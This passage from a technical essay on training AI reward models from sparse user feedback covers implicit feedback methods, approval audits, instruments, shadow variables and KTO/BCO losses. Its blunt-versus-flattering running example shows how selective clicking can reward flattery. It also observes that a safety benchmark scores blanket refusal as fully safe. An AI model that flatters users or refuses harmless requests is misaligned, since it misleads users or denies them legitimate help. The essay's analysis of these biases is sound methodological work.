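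The scores aren't approval rates, so the developer must choose a cutoff for which outputs count as good. The differences between scores are also unreliable. Suppose two responses have 90% and 80% approval, and the developer uses the log-odds of a thumbs-up as the reward, with β = 1. With a constant r+, training favors the better response too weakly, as in the earlier example. If r+ is 2% for the better response and 0.5% for the other, training favors the better one too strongly, multiplying its odds relative to the other by 4.6 instead of 2.25. The condition holds in both cases, but it doesn't determine how strongly training should favor the better response.

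The condition doesn't always hold, either. Users may approve of nearly every unit conversion but hardly ever rate one, while a clever poem with lower approval gets many thumbs-ups. The condition is more plausible for responses to the same prompt, which are the comparisons that matter most in training. The blunt and flattering answers still violate it, because the blunt answer has higher approval but a thumbs-up rate of 0.14%, compared with 0.6% for the flattering one.

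### ImplicitRM: sorting outputs into four hidden groups

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to learn approval and reporting together. They describe it for data on which responses users copy, but a log of thumbs-ups alone has the same form. The method trains one network to estimate q, the probability that the user approves, and another to estimate t, the probability that the user acts on an opinion. It assumes that a user copies a response only if they both approve and act, and that these two events are independent given the prompt and response.

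Every output belongs to one of four groups. A copied output must belong to the group in the first row of the table. For an uncopied output, the method uses the current estimates to calculate the probability of each of the other three groups. The last column shows these probabilities for q = 60% and t = 1%.

| Group | Copied? | Probability if not copied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves and acts | Yes | 0 | 0% |
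| Disapproves and acts | No | (1 − q) × t / (1 − q × t) | 0.4% |
| Approves, doesn't act | No | q × (1 − t) / (1 − q × t) | 59.8% |
| Disapproves, doesn't act | No | (1 − q) × (1 − t) / (1 − q × t) | 39.8% |

Training repeats the following steps on batches of outputs:

1. The two networks estimate q and t for each output.
2. The algorithm computes the group probabilities and holds them fixed for the rest of the step.
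3. It adjusts the approval network toward the combined probability of the two groups that approve.
4. It adjusts the action network toward the combined probability of the two groups that act.

Both adjustments use the ordinary logistic loss, with the group probabilities in place of known labels. In the example, the approval network treats an uncopied output as 59.8% good and 40.2% bad. Wang and colleagues derive the two losses from a lower bound on the likelihood of the observed copies, so the aim of training is to make those copies as probable as possible. Both networks are small and take their input from a language model that doesn't change during training. A small constant keeps the calculation stable.

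This is close to the alternating method of Bekker and colleagues, which calculates the probability of approval for unlabeled examples in the same way. But their reporting model uses only the features that affect reporting, whereas both of ImplicitRM's networks use all the features.

A developer with a thumbs-down button can't just add thumbs-downs to ImplicitRM, because t applies equally to users who approve and users who disapprove. With two buttons, this would mean r+ = r- for every output. The thumbs-up share would then equal approval, so the action network would be unnecessary.

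### Results on simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets. HelpSteer has scores for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has scores for how harmful a response is. They split the responses in each dataset into good and bad at the median score, simulated users copying responses, and trained reward models on this simulated feedback. The table gives R² on the original labels, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

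| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: uncopied means bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| SDR, a doubly robust method | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Non-negative risk | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| SelectMix, for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. Its lead was smaller by other measures, and SelectMix had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM also beat the naive method on PKU-SafeRLHF with five other underlying language models. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over the naive method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of good responses, and 0.10 when they copied 90%. The researchers didn't test feedback rates near the 1% or less that is common for thumbs.

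They then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two small language models with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, judged whether the answers to harmful requests were safe. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for the naive reward model, the best of three other methods, and ImplicitRM.

| Model | Benchmark | Naive | Best other | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
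| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 83.8 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongReject | 90.1 | 94.4 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuardMix | 76.5 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 90.8 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrongReject | 92.2 | 95.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuardMix | 80.9 | 87.0 | 89.7 |

The gains are consistent, so the more accurate reward model produced safer answers. However, the judge counts any refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests.

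### What the unbiasedness theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss for the approval network is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But the algorithm computes these probabilities from its own estimates of q and t, so meeting that condition would require already knowing approval, which is what the network is being trained to estimate. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach the right estimates if it starts from wrong ones.

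Without further assumptions, a log of copies or thumbs-ups determines only the product q × t, not the two factors separately. A thumbs-up rate of 0.6% fits 60% approval with 1% reporting as well as it fits 30% approval with 2% reporting. The algorithm can't tell such pairs apart either. If the product of its two estimates matches the observed rate, the group probabilities, averaged over a large log, reproduce both estimates, so training leaves both networks unchanged.

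We can follow this for a single kind of output with a thumbs-up rate of 0.6%. Suppose both estimates are free to take any value, each step moves them all the way to their targets, and the small stabilizing constant is zero. Each step then multiplies both estimates' differences from 100% by the same factor, so the ratio (1 − q)/(1 − t) never changes and the starting values determine the result.

| Starting q | Starting t | Final q | Final t |
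|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 1.0% |
| 64% | 50% | 29% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.0% | 60% |

All four results predict the thumbs-ups equally well. In the last row, the networks have swapped the roles they had in the first. This can happen because the algorithm's formulas treat q and t symmetrically. ImplicitRM's numbers would differ because it takes smaller steps and its networks share what they learn across outputs. This sharing also restricts which pairs of estimates the networks can represent, much as a logistic form does, but the paper doesn't show that the restriction leads to the right pair.

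The approval network can end up giving every output 100%, with the action network explaining all the differences. Bekker and colleagues warned about this in 2018, showing that the expected loss, calculated with this kind of group probability, is zero for a classifier that labels everything positive. When good and bad examples overlap, they recommend estimating the reporting rates and then retraining the classifier with inverse-propensity weights. This avoids the problem with the loss, but it still depends on the estimated rates being right.

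Separate data on one of the two factors would remove the ambiguity. Kato, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data*, consider advertising, where a purchase requires that a person both saw the advertisement and wanted the product. If another dataset records who saw it, and seeing it is independent of wanting the product given the recorded features, then

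probability of wanting = probability of purchase / probability of exposure.

To reach this ratio, their algorithm repeatedly multiplies the previous estimate by the chance of not being exposed and then adds the purchase rate. It converges from any starting point because the exposure rate is known. Convergence is slow when exposure is rare. At an exposure rate of 0.5%, it takes about 460 rounds to reduce the error tenfold. A chat developer can record whether an answer appeared on the user's screen, but can't tell from this whether a satisfied reader would have clicked. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) likewise recommends targeted interventions to overcome the limits of observational data.

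### Did the simulated clicks depend on the output?

If the data don't determine ImplicitRM's answer, its good test results may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues simulated the copies. According to their appendix, a user acts with probability 1 on a good response and 0.5 on a bad one. Actions on bad responses don't appear in the data, because only good responses can get a copy. The researchers then hid or restored copies of good responses at random until they reached the desired share.

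Every good response in a dataset therefore had the same chance of being copied, whatever its topic, length or tone. This is the constant r+ that standard positive-unlabeled learning assumes. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores of those methods to selection that varies between responses, but their simulation had no such variation among good responses. Differences in tuning or a wrong class prior could explain the lower scores instead.

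Their ablation has the same weakness. When they froze the action network, R² fell from 0.787 to 0.646 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and they concluded that the chance of acting varies between responses. But a frozen network could also do badly because it is stuck at the wrong overall rate. When they prevented the method from recognizing good responses among the uncopied ones, R² fell to 0.685. This is better evidence that treating silence as disapproval does harm.

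The simulation also made the task easier by treating each response as simply good or bad, with no disagreement among users. Suppose half the responses are good, half of those get a copy, and the features separate good from bad perfectly. Two networks that start out identical would both estimate 71% for good responses, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and 0% for bad ones. The approval estimate for good responses should be 100%, yet R² would be 0.83, compared with 0.50 for the naive method. ImplicitRM's networks may not have behaved this way, but a method can get a high R² in such a test without correctly separating approval from reporting.

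A more demanding simulation would give equally good responses different chances of being copied, such as 40% for factual answers and 5% for conversation. It would also include pairs like the blunt and flattering answers, where the response that more users approve of is copied less often. If ImplicitRM still ranked those pairs correctly from several random starting points, the developer would have some evidence that it works when reporting depends on the output.

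## Collecting the data that settle the reporting rates

ImplicitRM relies on a guess about how a thumbs-up rate divides into approval and reporting, because its data don't measure either one separately. A developer who can still collect data can do better by measuring approval directly. For any one kind of output, the click counts leave only one number undetermined, so this measurement settles both reporting rates. Indirect evidence can also settle them and costs less, but it requires more assumptions.

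### Asking about random outputs

In an *audit*, the developer picks outputs at random and obtains judgments on them. To measure approval, the developer has to ask the user who saw the output. Expert judges can assess intended behavior, which is different from approval.

Before generating each output, the system randomly selects it for rating with a probability of, say, 1 in 250. Once a selected output is complete, the system asks the user whether it was good. It logs every request for a rating, including those the user ignores.

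In the example log of 100,000 outputs, this produces 400 requests. Suppose all 400 users answer and 320 approve. Approval is then 80%, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, whereas the range without the audit was 0.4% to 99.2%. The log has 400 thumbs-ups and 800 thumbs-downs, so the reporting ratio is twice the odds of approval, or between about 6 and 10.5. r+ is close to 0.5%, and r- is between about 3% and 5%.

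The clicks don't improve the audit's estimate of overall approval in this log, but they can be used to estimate approval in later months if the reporting ratio stays the same. If users give 450 thumbs-ups and 750 thumbs-downs the next month, a ratio of 8 implies that approval has risen to 83%, and the developer can calculate this without asking anyone. A new interface or a new group of users can change the ratio, so the developer needs to repeat the audit from time to time.

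A reporting ratio measured on the whole log doesn't correct for differences in reporting between the groups within it. For example, 70% of users approved of the blunt answer to the business plan, and 60% approved of the flattering one. An audit of both together would find 65% approval. Their combined 740 thumbs-ups and 1,000 thumbs-downs would then imply a reporting ratio of 2.5. The true ratios are 10 for the blunt answer and 1 for the flattering one, so applying 2.5 to each gives 37% approval for the blunt answer and 79% for the flattering one, which is still the wrong order.

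The developer therefore needs an audit in each group that training will compare. With about 350 verdicts on each answer, the developer would detect a gap between 70% and 60% approval four times out of five. A margin of error of 4 points in each of 20 topics requires about 7,700 verdicts in total if approval is near 80%, and 12,000 if it is near 50%. The developer can collect somewhat fewer by auditing more heavily where they suspect that reporting differs, such as between tones of answer, and then weighting each group by its share of all outputs.

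### When the people asked don't answer

Many users will ignore the question. Suppose only 200 of the 400 reply, and 80% of those approve. Approval among all 400 would be 40% if everyone who ignored the question disapproved, and 90% if they all approved. The reporting ratio could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 18. This is much better than the log alone, but the range may be too wide for a decision.

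People who answer a survey can differ greatly from those who don't, even when the survey is careful. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studies a questionnaire that Statistics Norway sent to a random sample of adults during the 2020 lockdown. About 47% of the people invited online completed it. The researchers linked the whole sample to official records, so they also knew the earnings and employment of people who hadn't replied. Without assumptions about those people, the survey could only place the employment rate before the lockdown between 30% and 83%. The true rate was 57%. Adjusting for age, gender, schooling and immigration status left large errors, and for some outcomes made them worse.

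In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to handle nonresponse in mail surveys. Interviewers would visit a random sample of the people who hadn't replied, and each person in the sample would represent several others, so only a few people would have to be interviewed at greater expense.

In the chat audit, 200 users didn't answer. The developer picks 50 of them at random, shows them the output again on their next visit, and offers a small payment for a verdict. If all 50 reply and 30 approve, the estimate is

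0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%,

with a margin of about 7 points. The margin is wider than for a full audit because each of the 50 stands for four people.

If 10 of the 50 still refuse and 24 of the other 40 approve, approval is between 64% and 74%, ignoring sampling error. The range is now 10 points wide instead of 50. Assuming that the 10 who didn't answer are like the 40 who did can be badly wrong, as the Norwegian survey shows. The researchers randomly offered some people a better chance of winning a prepaid card, which raised participation from 46% to 52% but made the sample less representative. The participants' average earnings before the lockdown were 18% too high without the incentive and 30% too high with the largest incentives.

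People who answered only because of the incentive had earned about $6,800 a month, though that estimate is imprecise, compared with $3,700 for those who would have answered anyway. Using the first group to represent everyone who declined would put average earnings near $5,400, when the true average was $3,100. Dutz and colleagues therefore question the standard advice to raise the response rate in a subsample and give it more weight. Hansen and Hurwitz's method is safe when almost everyone in the second sample answers, so following up thoroughly with 50 people is better than following up halfheartedly with 200.

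A late rating may also differ from an early one. A user who liked a script when they read it may have run it by the next day and changed their mind. The developer should decide in advance which of the two opinions counts as approval, and ask every user at that stage.

### Varying how prominently the system asks

A cheaper experiment leaves rating voluntary but makes the request more noticeable for a random half of outputs. Those outputs end with a direct question, "Was this answer good?", above the usual two small buttons. The other half show only the buttons.

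The prominence of the request serves as an *instrument*. As *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021) defines it for missing data, an instrument is related to whether someone responds but not to the outcome, given what the analyst has recorded. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, spell out the conditions for survey requests. For a chat system they amount to the following:

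- The choice of request has nothing to do with what the user thinks of the output or how ready they are to rate it.
- The request doesn't change the user's verdict.
- The stronger request brings in more ratings, and nobody who would have rated with the small buttons stops rating because of it.
- The people it wins over report their opinions accurately on average.

A neutral question can meet these conditions if it appears on randomly chosen outputs after the answer has finished. A window that covers the answer while the user is still reading fails the second condition, because it annoys people and lowers their opinion of the answer. "Tell us what went wrong" also fails it, because it suggests that something did. A question that users must dismiss before typing again fails the last condition if they just press the nearer button.

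Suppose each version appears on 100,000 outputs.

| | Small buttons | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-ups | 400 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-downs | 800 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-up share | 33% | 67% |

This result shows that clicks depend on approval. If r+ and r- were equal within each version, both thumbs-up shares would equal the approval rate, so the two shares would match. Equal shares would have been weaker evidence that clicks don't depend on approval, since a reporting ratio of 8 in both versions would also produce them.

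The experiment also measures approval among the people whom the direct question won over. Following the formula in Harris and colleagues, divide the additional thumbs-ups by the additional clicks:

(4,000 − 400) / (6,000 − 1,200) = 75%.

This equals overall approval only if the question raises the reporting rate by the same number of percentage points among satisfied and dissatisfied users. I constructed the table from an approval rate of 80%, with r+ rising from 0.5% to 5% and r- from 4% to 10%, so the increase was slightly larger among dissatisfied users.

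Without a further assumption, the experiment provides little information about everyone else. Even with the direct question, 94% of outputs get no rating, so approval could be anywhere from 4% to 98%. The randomized incentives in Norway narrowed the possible range for employment only from 30–83% to 34–83%.

Economists often go further and assume a pattern in how opinions change as people become harder to reach. In the example, approval is 33% among the 1.2% of users who rate most readily and 75% among the next 4.8%. A straight line through these two groups passes 100% before 6% of users have answered. A curve that levels off would give a sensible estimate, but it would depend mostly on the choice of curve. Harris and colleagues use such a curve in a survey of students' career plans, where far fewer answers were missing than in a click log.

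Their main proposal is to record every repeated request and whether the person had answered by then, and to use the number of requests as the instrument. This works without randomization if people's opinions and their readiness to answer don't change over time. In a synthetic version of the Norwegian data, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value for five of six variables. If a chat developer asks for a rating once after the answer and again the next day, the condition fails whenever users change their minds after trying the advice.

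Different kinds of requests may reach people in different orders. Dutz and colleagues found that incentives and reminders changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. They distinguish people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. Similarly, some chat users probably notice the buttons but don't bother to rate, while others never look at them. A developer could vary the visibility of the buttons and the reward for rating separately.

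Results from other platforms give a rough idea of how much requests can increase feedback. In a survey of professors, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) raised completion from 1.9% with no incentive or reminder to 4.5% with both, and most of the increase came from the reminders. Steam, a store for computer games, began asking players for reviews after about three hours of play in 2019. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, compared reviews on either side of that threshold before and after the change. After the change, players just above the threshold left 4.25 times as many reviews as those just below it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at the threshold grew by 6.6 percentage points.

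Prompting or rewarding users for ratings can raise or lower the average rating. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) found that customers of four online retailers gave ratings up to half a star higher when an email had prompted them. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) describes a randomized experiment on Airbnb that offered some guests a $25 coupon for a review and sent others only a reminder. The coupon raised the review rate by 53% and lowered the average rating, but still only 37% of the stays in the coupon group ended with a review.

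Asking users for ratings can also affect the ratings they volunteer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a study in which hotels that started soliciting reviews received 15.5% fewer unsolicited ones, but Askalidis and Malthouse saw no such change among existing reviewers. To guard against this effect, a developer can assign each user to one version of the request and keep the two groups' clicks separate.

### Shadow variables

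A *shadow variable* is the reverse of an instrument. It is related to approval, but once we know whether the user approves, it doesn't help predict whether they click. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) gives the example of a survey that asks homeowners what their home is worth. The original purchase price predicts the current value but may have no separate effect on whether the owner answers.

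For a chat log, the developer could have a language model read every output, silent ones included, and judge whether it solved the task. Suppose the example log then looks like this:

| Judge's answer | Outputs | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 78,000 | 360 | 240 |
| Not solved | 22,000 | 40 | 560 |

Let u be the number of approved outputs that each thumbs-up represents, which is 1/r+, and let d be the number of disapproved outputs that each thumbs-down represents, or 1/r-. If the judge's answer is a valid shadow variable, u and d are the same in both rows, so

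360u + 240d = 78,000

40u + 560d = 22,000.

The solution is u = 200 and d = 25, so approval is 400 × 200 / 100,000 = 80%. The calculation is the same as the one for recipes and tax answers, with the judge's verdict in place of the topic. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) confirms that a yes-or-no shadow variable is enough for a yes-or-no outcome.

The judge doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its errors are unrelated to clicking. A harsher judge might mark only half of all outputs as solved, and the equations would still give 80%. This is a considerable advantage over substituting the judge's verdicts for the users' own.

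The estimate's precision depends on how well the judge separates good outputs from bad. In the table, the judge calls 90% of approved outputs and 30% of disapproved ones solved. The estimated approval rate then has a chance range of about 76% to 84%, as narrow as the range from auditing 400 outputs. If the judge instead called 60% and 50% solved, the thumbs-up rates in the two rows would differ by only 0.033 percentage points, with a typical chance error of 0.040, so the estimate could take almost any value. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines this problem, which arises as the variable's relation to the outcome weakens.

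The method works if dissatisfied users are equally likely to click whether the answer solved the task or failed. Suppose instead that 2% of them click when it solved the task and 4.9% when it failed. The table would then have 120 and 680 thumbs-downs, and the equations would give 84% approval instead of 80%. That error may be tolerable. A judge that predicts how annoyed the user will be is a worse choice, because annoyance probably makes dissatisfied users more likely to click. In the business-plan example, the answer's tone is unsuitable for the same reason.

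Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested which questions make good shadow variables. They used 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had all rated from one to five. They prompted language models to play customers with different personalities and give the probability that each customer would leave a rating. With other prompts, they had language models assess the conversations as the same customer, as a typical customer or as a neutral auditor.

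A yes-or-no judgment can't determine a five-level rating, so the researchers computed a range instead of a single value. The range for the mean rating was 0.23 stars wide on average, compared with 2.05 without a shadow variable. Neutral auditors gave somewhat narrower ranges than models that imitated the customer, and simple questions about whether the problem was solved did best. Details of the customer's personality can make a prediction more accurate, but they also carry information about who leaves ratings.

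These results come from much denser feedback than thumbs provide. A width of 2.05 stars on this scale means about half the ratings were present. Among customers with the same opinion, the chance of responding varied by up to 4.5 percentage points depending on the model's assessment. That is a small violation when half of them respond, but r+ in the example log is only 0.5%. The simulated customers may also have behaved more regularly than real ones.

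The logged data can't confirm that a shadow variable is valid. A judge with three possible answers allows a partial test, because it gives three equations in two unknowns, which may have no solution if the variable is invalid. A small audit is a stronger check. If 80% of the users who answer the audit approve but the shadow variable gives an estimate of 55%, either the audit or the shadow variable is flawed.

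### Assuming a range for the rates

A developer who can't run an experiment may still have a rough idea of how people click. Morandi and Viswanathan build such ideas into a Bayesian model, in which the analyst gives each unknown a probability distribution, called a *prior*, and then updates it with the data. They use informative priors for reporting but deliberately not for approval. The prior for r+ is centered on 7% and the one for the reporting ratio on 2.5, and both allow wide variation between topics.

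They tested the model in the simulation described earlier, which hid GPT-4's grades for responses from UltraFeedback. The simulation covered 10,232 responses in 18 topics, with a true approval rate of 62.5%. Satisfied users clicked on 2% to 12% of outputs, depending on the topic. The table compares all the estimates.

| Method | Estimated approval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share of all clicks | 26.2% | |
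| Clicks weighted by the inverse of each topic's click rate | 37.9% | |
| Equal reporting rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users in each topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| One r+ and one r- for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Rates vary by topic, vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Rates vary by topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Only the last interval contains the true value. The model with equal rates missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the intervals from the informed priors contained it every time. Those intervals were typically about 40 points wide, and their centers were too low in 45 of the 50 runs.

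The comparison shows that information about reporting can correct an estimate that a more elaborate model can't. It is weaker evidence that a developer would have the right information. The prior for r+ was centered on 7%, the midpoint of the simulation's range, and the paper describes the default as calibrated for the simulator. True approval was also 62.5% in every run, so an interval from about 40% to 75% would always contain it, and the test doesn't show how the method would do on a product with 90% approval. When the researchers removed the difference in reporting rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the informed estimate was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain thumbs-up share.

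A dashboard shows the thumbs-up rate, q × r+, and the thumbs-down rate, (1 − q) × r-, but not the reporting rates r+ and r- themselves. Morandi and Viswanathan nevertheless argue that operators can read the centers of the priors off a dashboard without labeled outputs. As noted earlier, the first guess at the reporting ratio depends on assuming 50% approval, and so does the guess for r+, which is twice the thumbs-up rate.

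In the example log, this gives an r+ of 0.8% and a ratio of 2. Putting either guess back into the equations gives an approval rate of exactly 50%, as it would for any log. The wide prior for the ratio has 95% of its probability between about 0.6 and 6.5, which corresponds to approval between 24% and 76%. This range is also the same for every product, and it excludes the example's 80% approval rate.

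The paper recommends setting the priors once and keeping them for later versions of the model. The estimates can then move with the clicks, so they may track changes reasonably well if reporting habits stay the same, but their starting level is still an assumption. The paper also advises comparing the estimate with a small set of outputs that people have judged. If those outputs are a random sample and the judges are the users who received them, this is an audit, and the developer can take the reporting ratio from it instead of from the dashboard.

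### Testing how much the conclusion depends on the ratio

Some uncertainty about the reporting ratio will usually remain, even after an audit, if many users didn't answer or the audit is a few months old. A *sensitivity analysis* works out the conclusion for each plausible value. For the example log, the results are:

| Reporting ratio | Implied approval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 8 | 80% |
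| 12 | 86% |
| 16 | 89% |

A developer who considers any ratio from 4 to 16 possible should report approval of 67% to 89%, or 64% to 90% after allowing for random variation in the clicks. The developer should not treat any value in the range as more likely than another without a reason.

It is often more useful to start from the decision and work out which reporting ratio would change it. Suppose the team will release a feature if more than 70% of users approve. With these counts, approval is above 70% whenever the reporting ratio is above 4.7, so the team only needs to find out whether the ratio exceeds 4.7, and a small audit might be enough.

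The same approach works for comparing versions of a model. The next version of the model in the earlier example received 500 thumbs-ups and 700 thumbs-downs, compared with 400 and 800 before, so its ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs is 1.43 times as high. The new version therefore has higher approval unless its reporting ratio has fallen by more than 30%, for instance from 8 to below 5.6. A fall of that size is possible if the new version also writes in a different style, so in that case the developer should audit both versions.

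For the business plan, the flattering answer has 6.4 times as many thumbs-ups per thumbs-down as the blunt one. Users therefore prefer the flattering answer unless the reporting ratio is more than 6.4 times as high for the blunt one. A developer who assumed that tone could change the ratio by at most a factor of three would wrongly conclude that users prefer the flattering answer, because the true factor is ten. The assumed range for this factor has to come from measurements on answers that differ in the same way as the ones being compared, so a few hundred audited verdicts on blunt and flattering answers would be more useful here than any number of verdicts from another product.

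## Training the language model on clicks

A developer can learn from an audit that dissatisfied users are ten times as likely as satisfied ones to rate a blunt answer, but that both groups are equally likely to rate a flattering one. How to use this in training depends on the method. With KTO, the developer must weight each click, and with BCO, the developer must correct the model's log-odds. With a separate reward model, the developer can correct the scores after the reward model produces them.

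### KTO's loss for a single click

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. In KTO, the outcome is the change that training makes to a response's probability:

h(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

If the model has become three times as likely to write the response, h is 1.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this the implied reward. KTO subtracts a reference point z, multiplies by β, and applies the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), which turns log-odds into a probability:

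loss for a thumbs-up = w+ × [1 − σ(β(h − z))]

loss for a thumbs-down = w- × [1 − σ(β(z − h))].

The weights w+ and w- set how much each kind of click counts.

In theory, z is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model, calculated as the average of h over responses the model currently writes. If the model makes a good response more likely only by drifting from the reference model in general, z rises with h and the loss doesn't improve. Writing new responses at every step would be slow, so KTO estimates z from the current batch of examples. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages h over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. All examples in the batch share this estimate. In one test, removing z lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5.

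The loss flattens at both ends, so a thumbs-up on a response the model already makes very unlikely has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabeled examples, though they warn that it may also ignore difficult examples that the model needs. The flattening doesn't protect against selective clicking, because every click on the blunt and flattering answers was truthful and the bias came from which users didn't click.

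### Balancing thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(w+ × number of thumbs-ups) / (w- × number of thumbs-downs)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, w- would be 1 and w+ between 10 and 15. They found this range by experiment and suggest going below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones. In the example log, with 400 thumbs-ups and 800 thumbs-downs, w+ would be between 2 and 3.

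They tested the rule on pairs of good and bad responses, randomly discarding more and more of the good ones. With 90% of the good responses gone, they set w+ to 13.33 and w- to 1, and a Llama-7B model still did better than one trained on paired data with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting model won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

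These results show that KTO can learn from unpaired and very unbalanced data, but not that it can handle selective reporting, because every good response had the same chance of being discarded. The discards reduced r+ to a tenth of its value for every output, and the researchers knew that factor. A test of selective reporting would discard most of the good blunt answers and few of the good flattering ones, then check which kind the model learned to write.

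We can work out what KTO does with a selective log. Suppose a share s of the clicks on a response are thumbs-ups. Because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the two losses pull in exactly opposite directions, and training raises the response's probability if

w+ × s > w- × (1 − s)

and lowers it otherwise. This treats z as fixed, as KTO does when it computes each update. With w+ = 2 and w- = 1, the cutoff is a thumbs-up share of one third. If the reporting ratio is 8 for debugging questions and 1 for holiday plans, KTO encourages a debugging answer only if more than 80% of users approve of it, but it encourages any holiday plan that more than 33% approve of.

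To correct for this, the developer can divide the weight of each thumbs-up by r+ and of each thumbs-down by r-, using the rates for that kind of output. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention in passing that more complex weights could serve this purpose. The example log would then have a weighted ratio of 80,000 to 20,000, or 4. The developer can bring the ratio back to between 1 and 1.5 by multiplying all thumbs-up weights by the same number, between 0.25 and 0.375. KTO then encourages responses whose approval is above a cutoff between 73% and 80%, which is the same for debugging and holidays.

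### BCO and its link to paired training

BCO trains the language model as a classifier that tells thumbs-up responses from thumbs-down ones, with βh as its log-odds. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* justifies this by proving that the classifier's loss is always larger than the DPO loss. Take a good response with implied reward h₁ and a bad response to the same prompt with h₂. The two losses are

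DPO: −log σ(βh₁ − βh₂)

classifier: −log σ(βh₁) − log σ(−βh₂).

Write a for βh₁ and b for −βh₂. Since −log σ(u) = log(1 + e^−u), the DPO loss is log(1 + e^−(a+b)). The classifier's loss is log[(1 + e^−a)(1 + e^−b)], which multiplies out to

log(1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b).

The two extra terms are positive, so the classifier's loss is larger. Reducing it therefore lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss.

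The upper bound is closer to the DPO loss when the extra terms are small. Subtracting δ from both rewards doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on their difference, but it changes the extra terms to e^−(βh₁ − δ) + e^(βh₂ − δ). Their sum is smallest when δ is the midpoint of βh₁ and βh₂. With unpaired clicks, BCO sets δ, the *reward shift*, to the midpoint between the average reward of all thumbs-up responses and that of all thumbs-down responses, and updates it during training.

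The paper compares the methods on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators scored every response for helpfulness. Scores of 4 became thumbs-ups and lower scores became thumbs-downs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, before training on these labels. It scored 31.4 after training with the paper's method, 29.5 with DPO and 27.8 with KTO. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

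KTO may have been at a disadvantage here. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. The appendix also gives thumbs-downs a KTO weight of 1.58, although they already made up 61% of the HelpSteer2 labels. Unless this is a misprint, the weighted ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs was about 0.4, instead of between 1 and 1.5. In any case, HelpSteer2 has no silent outputs, and the paper names the lack of real-world tests with binary feedback as its main limitation.

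### Matching the prompts

The proof assumes that the good and the bad response answer the same prompt, but in a click log the thumbs-ups may be mostly for poems and the thumbs-downs mostly for code. The first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, tried to correct for this with *density-ratio weights*. A second classifier uses only the prompt to estimate the odds that it came from the thumbs-up set rather than the thumbs-down set. The method weights each thumbs-down by these odds, so that the weighted thumbs-downs cover the same mix of prompts as the thumbs-ups.

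The weights are based on the assumption that the two sets of clicks differ only in their prompts. They work well if r+ and r- vary between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. Where users complain eight times as readily, the prompt classifier detects eight times as many thumbs-downs per thumbs-up, and each thumbs-down gets an eighth of the weight, so the reporting ratio cancels out. The prompt's average approval also cancels out, but this is harmless when choosing between responses to one prompt.

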